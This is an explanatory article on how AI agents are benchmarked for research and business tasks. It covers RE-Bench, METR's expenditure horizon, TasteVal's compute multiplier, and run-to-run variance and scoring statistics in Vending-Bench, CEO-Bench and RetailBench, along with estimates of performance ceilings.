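Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists the pass rates from METR's run logs. o1-preview passed 1% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3%, o3 19%, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. As a pass/fail test, *RE-Bench* is therefore nearly saturated. The pass rates don't show whether Opus 4.6 barely reaches the pass mark or far exceeds it, or whether it would still outperform people after 32 hours.

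AI companies have used *RE-Bench* for safety decisions. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models, especially in Scaling Law Experiment and in an environment about speeding up language model training. Its overall score was still well below the level at which the company would look more closely at whether the model could automate AI research. In METR's logs, Gemini 3 Pro passed 35% of the time, which is consistent with DeepMind's result.

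System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, also include less direct evidence. According to METR, the card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a survey in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on its harness. METR finds such answers useful but hard to turn into a measure of research speed.

### The crossing point in dollars

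Hours are an awkward unit for comparing people with agents, because an hour of an agent's time can cost very different amounts. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring the crossing point in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an agent achieves more improvement than a person for the same money, and above which it achieves less.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The contest has a long record of human work, and by April 2026 it also included four recent contributions by AI agents, as METR (2026) noted in an earlier analysis.

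METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs $2,500. It then gave agents up to $10,000 and five days each to speed up a program that took 85.56 seconds to run. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would make it about 4% faster. METR estimated that agents and people would produce equal speedups at a budget of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

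These figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If 1% costs people $1,000, the crossing point for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 the crossing point rises to $14,400. METR thinks its $2,500 estimate is probably too low, since one contributor had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. The agents' costs were probably too high, because the agents had 32 chips available all the time and ran many wasteful experiments. Both errors would make people look more cost-effective relative to the agents than they are.

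Newer models have made more progress on the speedrun. In trials by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents worked for days without internet access, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the others. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

A research engineer has to decide which experiments to run and then write the code for them. *RE-Bench* tests both skills at once, so an agent can do well by programming quickly even if it chooses experiments badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two.

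The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. The researcher reads the report but never sees the code, then designs the next experiment. It continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Human experts work with the same coding agent, which isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

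Two monitoring programs keep the roles separate. One rejects descriptions that contain code or are so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. The other rejects reports in which the coding agent suggests what to try next.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they describe one they didn't use. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score is its prediction error averaged equally across the languages. Giving each language an equal share would require 55.5 million tokens of Zulu, but the pool has only 12 million, so the model would train on the same Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to find out whether this repetition is better than using more text in other languages, and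 each test uses up chip time.

The fixed coding agent makes high scores easier to interpret. A model can't gain an advantage by writing faster code, and an expert who is out of practice at programming loses little. Having to use a separate coding agent doesn't seem to hold models back. Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it did both the directing and the coding itself, at roughly half the cost. That check covers only one model, and experts who are used to writing their own code could be held back more.

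### Why efficiency has no maximum

*TasteVal*'s main measure is how much chip time a researcher needs:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs / chip hours the model needs, for the same score

If the best expert reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. For a weaker model, the multiplier is the fraction of the 40 hours that the best expert needs to match the model's final score. The best expert matched o1's 40-hour score in about 7% of that time, or roughly three hours, so o1's multiplier is 0.07.

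The data limits how good a final score can get, since no language model can predict text perfectly, but the formula for the multiplier has no maximum. A model that needs ten hours gets 4, one that needs five gets 8, and each further halving of the time doubles the multiplier.

In practice, a model can't match the expert before its first experiment has finished. If that takes one hour, the multiplier can't exceed 40. The multiplier also doesn't measure anything the model achieves after passing the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid both problems by comparing strong models with Claude Opus 5 and then converting the result. If Opus 5 is 1.3 times as efficient as the expert and a future model is four times as efficient as Opus 5, the future model's multiplier is about 5.2. They can extend the scale later by adding stronger reference models. The conversion is rough because the ratio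 between two references varies up to ninefold from task to task.

### How the models compare with the best expert

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The table gives some of their results from October 2026. The last column compares final scores, regardless of how long the model took to reach them.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% range | Final score relative to the best expert |
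|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Opus 5, forced to think longer | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 | 1.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.24–1.11 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 |
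| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, meaning it reaches the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours, but its final results are only 14% better. The two figures can differ this much because progress slows down late in a run. For example, someone who spends the last 20 hours going from 0.9 to 1.0 can fall far behind in time while staying close in score.

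The two measures also show very different rates of progress. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The relative final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The faster trend matters to a company short of chips, but it doesn't mean that the solutions are improving at that rate.

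Opus 4.6 scores only 0.40 here, although it passed *RE-Bench*'s human-based mark 97% of the time. The tasks are different, but the contrast shows that a pass rate is a poor guide to performance on longer work.

Within *TasteVal*'s limits, experts no longer overtake the best models as they did in Wijk and colleagues' study. Opus 5.5's multiplier would still have been between 2.0 and 2.4 if every run had stopped at any point from 10 hours onwards, and Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear sign that more chip time would put the experts ahead. A run costs $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, or about 32 times as much. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against cost, Opus 5.5 did better than people for less money, so there is no expenditure horizon to measure.

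This is consistent with METR's speedrun results. Those runs used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which both also scored below the best expert in *TasteVal*. Specialists had also spent two years improving the speedrun program, whereas the *TasteVal* tasks were new to everyone.

People may still have an advantage when nobody tells them how to measure success. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, and Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried this version, so they might have slowed down too. The strongest experts were also more careful about noise than Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

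Models and experts differed less in originality. Neither the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified nor the experts' submissions contained a newly invented component.

### Who the experts are

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task. They compare the best expert attempt on each task with a model's average over six runs, which favours the experts. If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the typical expert. Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert is therefore probably larger than its lead over this baseline.

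With only two or three people per task, however, the baseline depends on who took part, and one outstanding researcher could raise it a lot. The range of 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5 doesn't include this uncertainty, because the calculation varies the tasks and the models' runs but keeps the experts' results fixed. *RE-Bench* had about ten attempts per environment, which makes its estimate of the typical expert more reliable but still provides little evidence about the best in the field.

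The tasks were also new to the experts. METR's human participants have relevant expertise but little context on the specific task, according to AI Engineer's account of a METR talk. An engineer who had worked on the same program for months would waste less time at the start, which is when the agents in *RE-Bench* were furthest ahead. Jaffe and Sherburn reduced this problem by paying each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

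Their experts still had to learn how to instruct the coding agent. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no chip time, and they became much rarer towards the end of the runs. The experts also had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help, so the results don't show how Opus 5.5 compares with a researcher who uses such a model. METR expects that a person and an agent together can often do better than either alone.

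Pay determines the human cost in the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate it at $119 an hour and METR at $150. Pay can also affect how hard people try, since an hourly wage alone gives them less reason to keep looking for a better idea than a public record does.

Some benchmarks don't include human experts for comparison. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training methods in ten research projects. A project's existing method scores 0.1, and the best conceivable result scores 1.0. The strongest system averaged 0.250. This kind of test is much cheaper to set up than one with dozens of paid experts, but it can't show whether an expert would have reached 0.15 or 0.5 in the same four hours.

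## How much scores vary between runs, and when they separate two systems

Evaluators rarely repeat a long test more than a few times. *CEO-Bench* uses three runs per model, the original *Vending-Bench* five, and *TasteVal* six per task. With so few runs, even a large gap between two models can be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one *CEO-Bench* run and went bankrupt in the other two, even though Chen and colleagues started all three from the same random seed to keep the simulated market as similar as possible.

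### Why long runs spread out

Ordinary daily luck explains little of the spread between runs. Suppose an agent's profit averages $40 a day with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $40, and each day is independent of the others. Good and bad days mostly cancel out over a year, so the yearly total has a standard deviation of only about $764, or 5% of its $14,600 average.

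Events with lasting effects spread the results much further. For example, profits compound when an agent reinvests them. In an invented example, an agent starts with $500, and each month is equally likely to multiply its money by 1.6 or by 0.9. After twelve months, the average balance is 500 × 1.25¹², or $7,276. A run with six good and six bad months ends with $4,458. The worst possible run ends with $141 and the best with $140,737, because a balance can rise a long way but can't fall far below zero.

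This distribution has a heavy tail. Only 7% of runs have nine or more good months, but they account for 32% of the average. An evaluator who does five runs has a 68% chance of seeing none of these runs, and in that case will typically get an average of about $5,340, which is 27% too low.

A mistake that ends the business has an even more lasting effect. If the agent also has a 2% chance each month of losing everything, about 22% of runs end at zero. The table gives three averages for both versions. The median is the middle result, and the geometric mean of *n* results is the *n*th root of their product.

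| Version | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bankruptcies | $7,276 | $4,458 | $4,458 |
| 2% monthly risk of bankruptcy | $5,710 | $2,508 | $0 |

A start-up in *CEO-Bench* is closer to this example than a vending machine is, because it can keep reinvesting its profits in advertising and product development. One machine has limited space, so its operator soon runs out of ways to reinvest. That may be why the leading models' results vary much less in *Vending-Bench 2* than in *CEO-Bench*.

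Results varied widely in the first *Vending-Bench*, where many runs collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average net worth was more than twice o3-mini's, but Backlund and Petersson report that Sonnet made a profit in only three of its five runs and o3-mini in four. Sonnet's three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,375, since the other two ended between $476 and $500. Sonnet was the better choice for someone who could run it several times, but o3-mini was arguably better for someone who had only one attempt and mainly wanted to avoid a loss.

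### Arithmetic and geometric means

Andon Labs lets visitors to the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard switch between the arithmetic and the geometric mean, which can change the order of two models. Suppose a volatile agent ends five runs with $2,000, $14,000, $15,000, $16,000 and $18,000, and a steady one with $11,000, $11,200, $11,500, $11,800 and $12,000. The volatile agent has the higher arithmetic mean ($13,000 compared with $11,500) but the lower geometric mean (about $10,390 compared with $11,494).

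The arithmetic mean suits someone who runs many such businesses at once and pools the money. The geometric mean is better for an owner who reinvests all the earnings from each run in the next, because a bad result then reduces every later one.

The geometric mean doesn't work when a run ends at zero, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't really help, because the result depends on the number chosen. If the volatile agent's worst run ended in bankruptcy, counting it as $1 would give a geometric mean of about $2,270, while counting it as one cent would give about $904. For tests with frequent bankruptcies, it is clearer to publish the share of bankrupt runs and the average of the other runs separately.

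### GPT-6 Astra against Claude Opus 5

The leaderboard of 23 September 2026 lists GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 ± $1,074 and Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094. The strength of the evidence for Astra's lead depends on what the ± represents.

A standard deviation measures how much single runs differ, while a standard error measures how uncertain their average is. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with five runs it is less than half the standard deviation.

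| Meaning of ± | Standard error of the $4,333 gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% range for the true gap | Chance of so large a gap between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | $2,353 | 1.8 | −$1,430 to $10,090 | About 12% |
| Standard deviation | $1,052 | 4.1 | $1,760 to $6,910 | About 0.6% |

(The ranges allow for the extra uncertainty of estimating the spread from only five runs.)

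Andon Labs doesn't define the figures where it reports them. In the 2025 paper, Backlund and Petersson drew bands of one standard deviation around their averages. But Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a guide to a newer Andon Labs benchmark in which agents draw floor plans from photographs, describes that benchmark's data as including a standard error. Neither source establishes which measure *Vending-Bench 2* uses. Astra is probably the better vending-machine manager either way, but that is close to certain only if the figures are standard errors.

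The number of runs is slightly unclear too. The leaderboard lists five, but a chart that Andon Labs published a day later shows the leaderboard's averages for both models and describes them as averages of six runs. Under any of these readings, Opus 5's lead of $245 over Opus 4.7 is at most about a quarter of a standard error, which is far too small to separate the two models.

Even a correctly labelled standard deviation can be ambiguous, because there are two formulas for it. Chen and colleagues report GPT-5.6 Sol's survival time in *CEO-Bench* as 294.0 ± 145.7 days. Runs of 500, 191 and 191 days reproduce both numbers, but only if the sum of the squared differences from the mean is divided by three, the number of runs. The usual formula for estimating spread from a sample divides by two, one less than the number of runs, and gives 178 days, which is 22% higher. The difference would be negligible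 with hundreds of runs.

### Picking the best run

Some benchmarks rank models by their best run instead of their average, which favours volatile agents. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of making $10 million that otherwise goes bankrupt would outrank one that always makes $4 million if any of its runs succeeded, even though it makes less on average.

| Runs per agent | Volatile agent's best run, on average | Steady agent's best run |
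|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 3 | $6.6 million | $4.0 million |
| 5 | $8.3 million | $4.0 million |
| 10 | $9.7 million | $4.0 million |

With three runs, the volatile agent has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, which is enough to beat an agent that earns a third more on average. More runs make this misranking more likely, even though they make an average more accurate.

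*CEO-Bench* uses the best of three runs. Chen and colleagues also plot every run and publish what the agents did, so readers can see the bankruptcies, but three runs give very little information about how common these are. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three of its runs, but its true bankruptcy rate could still be as high as 71%.

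In *RetailBench*, the supermarket simulation, the number of attempts also differs between models. Zhang and colleagues tried up to three agent frameworks, which prompt a model to plan and act in different ways, and kept each model's best valid run. They tested GPT-5.5 with only one framework because of the cost. It still ended with the highest net worth, so extra attempts can't explain its lead, though they could explain some of the order below it. Zhang and colleagues kept the best run because performance varies so much between runs, but that variation also makes the best run a misleading guide to the next one.

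### Rerunning Atari agents

Researchers training agents on Atari games had the same difficulty, since two training runs that differ only in the random seed can produce agents of very different strength. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained several agents 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, then drew small samples from these runs to imitate studies with only a few runs per game. The median score changed so much from sample to sample that one agent could appear to beat another by luck. Agarwal and colleagues recommended publishing a range with every overall score.

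They also proposed the interquartile mean as a replacement for the mean and median. To calculate it, a researcher pools the scores from all runs and games, removes the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Four runs on each of 26 games give 104 scores, and the interquartile mean is the average of the middle 52. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and varies less between runs than the median.

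The interquartile mean is a poor choice for scoring a business that sometimes fails, because it drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. An agent could go bankrupt in a quarter of its runs without lowering its score. If four runs end with $0, $9,000, $10,000 and $11,000, the interquartile mean is $9,500, while the ordinary mean is $7,500.

### Tiers

Since neighbouring places on a leaderboard often mean nothing, some researchers sort systems into tiers, groups whose scores the benchmark can't tell apart. In their November 2026 study, Dong and colleagues do this roughly as follows:

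1. For each pair of agents, they take the difference in score on every task and compare the average difference with its standard error.
2. They shuffle the agents' names within each task, as if all the agents were equally good, and note the largest difference that appears between any two. They repeat this many times.
3. They count a real difference only if it is larger than what shuffling usually produces.
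4. They go down the ranking. An agent starts a new tier when it is clearly worse than the leader of the current one.

The procedure uses the largest shuffled difference because the top agent's rank is partly luck. In simulations with ten equally good agents, this procedure wrongly separated them 3–6% of the time. A more common correction, applied only to the comparisons made while moving down the ranking, wrongly separated them 11–24% of the time.

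Pass/fail leaderboards look weak under this test. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified formed three tiers in September 2024 and form one now. The benchmark can reliably detect gaps of about 6.3 percentage points or more, but no two neighbours in the top ten are more than 1.4 points apart. Detecting a 1.4-point gap would take about 20 times as many tasks. When Dong and colleagues corrected the top 30's results using stricter tests of the agents' code, 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs swapped places. Deleting the same share of passes at random swapped about as many pairs.

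They then scored the released runs of several benchmarks in three ways. The "pass/fail" column gives credit only for reaching a reference, such as the median human contestant or a gold medal. The next column adds partial credit below the reference, and the last also gives credit above it. Each number in the table is how many tiers the top systems form, so a higher number means a finer ranking. Two of the benchmarks, SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune, measure how much an agent speeds up existing programs.

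| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Partial credit below it | Credit above it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| *MLE-bench* | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On ALE-Bench, the official contest score also separates models into three tiers. Pass/fail scoring with the pass mark at the median human merges them into one. Adding partial credit below that mark doesn't separate them again, because the best models rarely fall below it. Rewarding the margin above the mark, with no partial credit below it, restores all three tiers. The exact number of tiers is somewhat uncertain because there are only 40 problems. When Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis on random resamples of the problems, the score that rewards the margin above the mark gave at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, while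 pass/fail always gave one.

A pass mark distinguishes only systems whose ability is close to it. Raising the pass mark to the level of each contest's winner separates the newest models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then score zero on every problem, so the benchmark can no longer compare those models.

The result is the opposite on *MLE-bench*, where medals separate the systems into four tiers and the continuous score into three. Dong and colleagues also calculate an index of how hard it is to tell the first and fifth systems apart given the noise, from 0 (clearly separated) to 1 (indistinguishable). It rises from 0.10 with medals to 0.73 with the continuous score.

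The cause is the heavy tail of Kaggle metrics. Suppose the median entry in a contest scores 0.990 and the gold threshold is 0.991. On a scale where the median is 0 and gold is 1, a prediction file that scores 0.9905 gets 0.5 and one that scores 0.993 gets 3. That difference of 0.0025, which may be luck with the test set, counts more than going from median to gold in any other contest. Such values increase the noise more than they increase the real differences between agents. Counting medals limits the effect of any one contest to a single medal won or lost.

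SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, but it puts all seven models in one tier, fewer tiers than any column in the table. The benchmark combines speedups with a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the worst results. If an agent makes three programs four times as fast and slows a fourth to a tenth of its speed, the harmonic mean of the speedups is 0.37, which counts as an overall slowdown. Averaging continuous scores can therefore lose more information than marking each task pass or fail.

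### The clipped log-ratio at work

Dong and colleagues recommend a ratio of logarithms, limited to values from 0 to 3. If a program runs in 80 seconds and an expert's version takes 20, the expert's version is four times as fast.

| Agent's program | Speedup | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | – | 0 | 0 |
| 100 seconds | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
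| 20 seconds | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 8 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 second | 80 | 26.33 | 3 |

Each halving of the running time adds 0.5 until the score reaches its limit. Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements that only a logarithm satisfies: the score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, and two successive improvements should earn the sum of what each would earn alone.

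The limit of 3 mainly protects against weak references. One expert in SWE-fficiency achieved a speedup of only 1.001. Without the limit, an agent that doubled that program's speed would score about 693, and this task alone would make up a third of the benchmark's score. It is better to leave such tasks out, as SWE-fficiency does. On ALE-Bench, where references are stronger, only 4% of runs reach the limit, and removing it does not change the newer models' tiers.

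Ratios have no clear meaning for quantities with no natural zero, which include many Kaggle metrics. For these quantities, Dong and colleagues use a linear score with the same limits. This linear score did worse than medals on *MLE-bench*. The limits reduce the heavy tail but don't remove it.

### How many runs a gap requires

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

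runs per system ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

| True gap | Runs per system |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16 |
| ½ standard deviation | 63 |
| ¼ standard deviation | 252 |

Halving the gap between two systems quadruples the number of runs needed to separate them. The rule gives one or two runs too few for the largest gaps, and it can give far too few when the scores have heavy tails.

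About four runs each would be enough to separate GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5 if the leaderboard's ± is a standard deviation, and about 13 if it is a standard error. Astra and GPT-6 Sol are only $1,087 apart, so separating them would take about 16 runs each in the first case and 77 in the second, assuming both vary as much as Astra does. Andon Labs reports API costs of $810 per run for Astra and $104 for Sol, which brings the total to roughly $14,600 or $70,400. Running Sol about 2.8 times as often as Astra would save nearly a fifth of that. Few evaluators would pay even the reduced price to settle second place, so it is sensible to call the two models tied.

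Short tasks are far cheaper to repeat. Dong and colleagues paid about $115 for 156 runs of 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, or 74 cents per run. In *CEO-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8's best run cost $348, so 30 runs at that price would cost over $10,000. Time can also limit repetition, since a run of the 2025 *Vending-Bench* took five to ten hours.

Using the same random seeds for two agents can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. If both agents face the same weather and customers, an evaluator can compare their scores seed by seed, and luck that affects both equally cancels out. If their paired scores have a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, the comparison needs half as many runs.

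This works only if the simulated world stays the same when agents act differently. With a single random number generator, one extra market study could use up a random number and change every later event. Chen and colleagues therefore give each part of the simulator its own generator, so agents that keep paying for market research discover new customer groups in the same order, whatever they do elsewhere in the company.

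But a shared seed can't remove the randomness in the agent's own decisions, which GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs suggest is the larger source of variation in *CEO-Bench*. Because every run uses seed 42, the results also describe only one market, which may happen to suit one model's strategy. Running each model once on each of the same ten seeds would cost about as much as running it ten times on seed 42, and would test it in ten markets.

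## Where the real ceiling lies

More runs make a score more precise, but they don't show how much higher it could go. To measure that headroom directly, an evaluator would have to know the best possible strategy, and nobody knows it for a simulated business. Researchers therefore estimate the ceiling from very different kinds of evidence.

### Assuming a good player

The $63,000 estimate for *Vending-Bench 2* is based on what a skilled player might earn. Andon Labs assumes the player sells the most profitable product the models had found, buys it at half price and keeps the machine optimally stocked. That would bring in $206 a day. Andon Labs counts 302 such days, presumably allowing about two months to get started, for a total of $62,212, or roughly $63,000 with the starting $500.

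In late 2025 this was more than eleven times the leading score. GPT-6 Astra cut the ratio to about four by September 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon cut it to 3.8 by November.

It is hard to say how soon a model might close the rest of the gap. The record would go from Astra's score to $63,000 in almost five years if it followed Andon Labs' straight-line trend of $822 a month. But the record also nearly tripled in ten months, and at that pace the same increase would take a little over a year.

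The estimate depends heavily on the assumed purchase price. In an invented example, a product sells for $5.00 and normally costs $2.50 wholesale. If the player buys it at half the wholesale price, the profit is $3.75 per unit. At the full wholesale price, the profit is $2.50 per unit, and the same sales earn about $137 a day, or $41,500 over 302 days. If suppliers gave the product away, the profit over the same period would be about $83,000.

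Epoch AI uses the estimate to conclude that top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled-human performance. That was more accurate in late 2025 than it is now. The estimate was also calculated rather than measured from a person playing the game.

Andon Labs also says it designed the benchmark to have no ceiling. Both statements can be true, because the estimate describes only one good strategy. The agent isn't limited to a fixed list of products. If it found more valuable products or a cheaper supplier, it could make more than $206 a day from the same number of sales.

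### Between a baseline and an upper bound

Chen and colleagues give two results for *CEO-Bench*, one that a simple program has achieved and a much higher one that no program has come close to.

The program is the rule-based baseline. Since it earned $15.8 million in a full 500-day run, the best possible result must be at least that high. (Human world records in Atari games set the same kind of lower bound.)

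Chen and colleagues tested 24 versions of the baseline, combining two price lists, two choices of target customers, three spending levels and two cash reserves. The best version used the higher price list and the highest spending level, and targeted only one of the 26 customer groups. When the best settings lie at the edge of the range searched, a wider search often finds better ones. The real ceiling is therefore probably well above $15.8 million.

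They calculated the estimate of $2.2 billion as follows:

1. They assume that the company wins every available customer in all 26 groups, charges the highest price each group will bear, and keeps them all through 16 monthly payments. This gives $6.69 billion in revenue, 71% of it from business customers.
2. They add the starting $1 million and subtract $2.16 billion in costs. The largest are computing, at $1.55 billion, and product development for particular customer groups, at $424 million. This leaves $4.53 billion.
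3. They multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for slow negotiations, delays in winning customers, and customers who leave because of unsolved problems.

The 0.49 appears to be a judgement, and it roughly halves the answer. The plan is also impossible to carry out as described, because it starts all ten levels of research on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, and the company has only $1 million. Chen and colleagues present the figure as a rough guide to headroom, not as a workable strategy.

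The discount also makes "upper bound" a doubtful name for the result, because it is less certain that no strategy could exceed a lower estimate. The lower estimate is still a cautious choice for showing that agents have room to improve. The table compares the three profitable agents' best runs with each figure.

| Model | Share of the baseline ($15.8 million) | Share of the estimate ($2.2 billion) | Share of the estimate before the discount ($4.53 billion) |
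|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 0.57% | 0.28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 0.51% | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 0.11% | 0.05% |

Fable 5 seems close to the maximum in one column and at only a small fraction of it in the other two. The baseline and the $2.2 billion estimate differ by a factor of 140, so a model's "share of the maximum" depends almost entirely on which one the reader uses as the maximum.

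### An oracle with hidden information

In the supermarket simulation *RetailBench*, the oracle policy that Zhang and colleagues wrote ended with a net worth of 131,510, more than five times as much as the best agent, GPT-5.5. The oracle follows fixed rules:

- It picks the two products in each of 20 categories that made the most profit before the store opened, which exactly fills the 40 places on the shelf.
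- It buys each product from the supplier with the highest quality score, and chooses the cheapest if several have the same score.
- It charges the price that produced the highest average profit in past records.
- It orders about six times its sales forecast, which it adjusts for the day's news.

Agents can't see the quality scores or the exact effect of a news story. They have to judge quality from reviews and return rates, so part of the gap is due to information they don't have.

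Much of the gap probably has causes other than the hidden data. The oracle ordered or repriced 38 products a day, while the agents handled one to eight. GPT-5.5's prices were on average 18% away from the most profitable past price, compared with 2% for the oracle, even though agents can look up past sales and profits. The agents placed 56% of their orders with the cheapest supplier and only 22% with the best one. A more careful agent could avoid many of these mistakes without any hidden data. Running the oracle's rules with return rates in place of the quality scores would show how much the hidden data is worth.

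The oracle's result isn't a ceiling either. Zhang and colleagues chose its settings by trying several combinations, and they note that its policy isn't optimal. The oracle ran short of at least one product on 122 of the 180 days. A better strategy with the same information could therefore earn more than 131,510, but it is unclear whether any strategy without that information could earn as much.

### Physical, exact and best-known limits

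Engineering tasks sometimes allow a firmer ceiling. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets one for each of 26 tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Scores run from 0% for an agent's starting solution to 100% for the ceiling. The ceilings are set in five different ways.

| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Every chess puzzle solved | May be out of reach |
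| Engineering limit | 6 | 95% of the way to a graphics chip's speed limit | Depends on the method used |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Concrete cost 0.37% below the best known design | A much better design may exist |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Most forecasting tasks | Depends on the quality of the reference |
| Target set by the task's authors | 2 | – | Rests on judgement |

The shortest time a program can take depends on how fast the chip can calculate and move data, and this physical limit can change with the program's method. In an invented example, a program has to read 6 gigabytes from memory that delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second, so it can't finish in less than 2 milliseconds. If the starting program takes 12 milliseconds, closing 95% of the gap to that limit means finishing in 2.5. But someone might find a method that reads only 3 gigabytes, which would lower the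 limit to 1 millisecond.

Cole and colleagues acknowledge that some ceilings may be unreachable and that agents may exceed others. They count any result above the ceiling as 100%, so a ceiling set too low would hide further progress. Only one of 112 aircraft designs reached the ceiling for that task, so it is reachable but evidently not easy to reach.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, at 54.6%, leaving 45.4 percentage points of headroom. Part of this headroom exists because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged at least two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the ceiling. The same agents would probably have less headroom on an ordinary set of engineering tasks.

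### How the scale changes the distance

Even when the maximum is known, how far a result is from it depends on the scale. *AI4AI-Bench* assigns 1.0 to the best possible value of a metric, but Chi and colleagues still had to choose a scale for each task.

One task is to remove parts of a language model while keeping it good at predicting text. The metric is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The project's own method gives 53.4, and one agent reduced this to 16.2.

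On a linear scale the agent covered 37.2 of the 52.4 points between 53.4 and 1, or 71% of the distance. Chi and colleagues use the logarithm instead, because perplexity is the exponential of the prediction error that training normally reduces:

(log 53.4 − log 16.2) / (log 53.4 − log 1) = (3.98 − 2.79) / 3.98 ≈ 30%

On the logarithmic scale, each halving of perplexity counts equally. Going from 53.4 to 26.7 covers 17% of the distance, and going from there to 13.35 covers another 17%. On the linear scale the same two steps cover 51% and 25%.

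The logarithm is the better choice here, but the endpoint is still perfect prediction, which no model can achieve on ordinary text. If the best achievable perplexity were 10, the agent would have covered 71% of the logarithmic distance, which happens to match the linear figure that Chi and colleagues rejected. The choice of endpoint can therefore matter as much as the choice of scale.

Other tasks in the same benchmark have endpoints that agents reach. On a puzzle-solving task, five of the 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort scored a perfect 1.0. An average far below 1.0 can therefore include a task on which the score can't improve. Claude Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting, one of the five, averaged 0.272 over all ten tasks but only 0.191 without the puzzle task.

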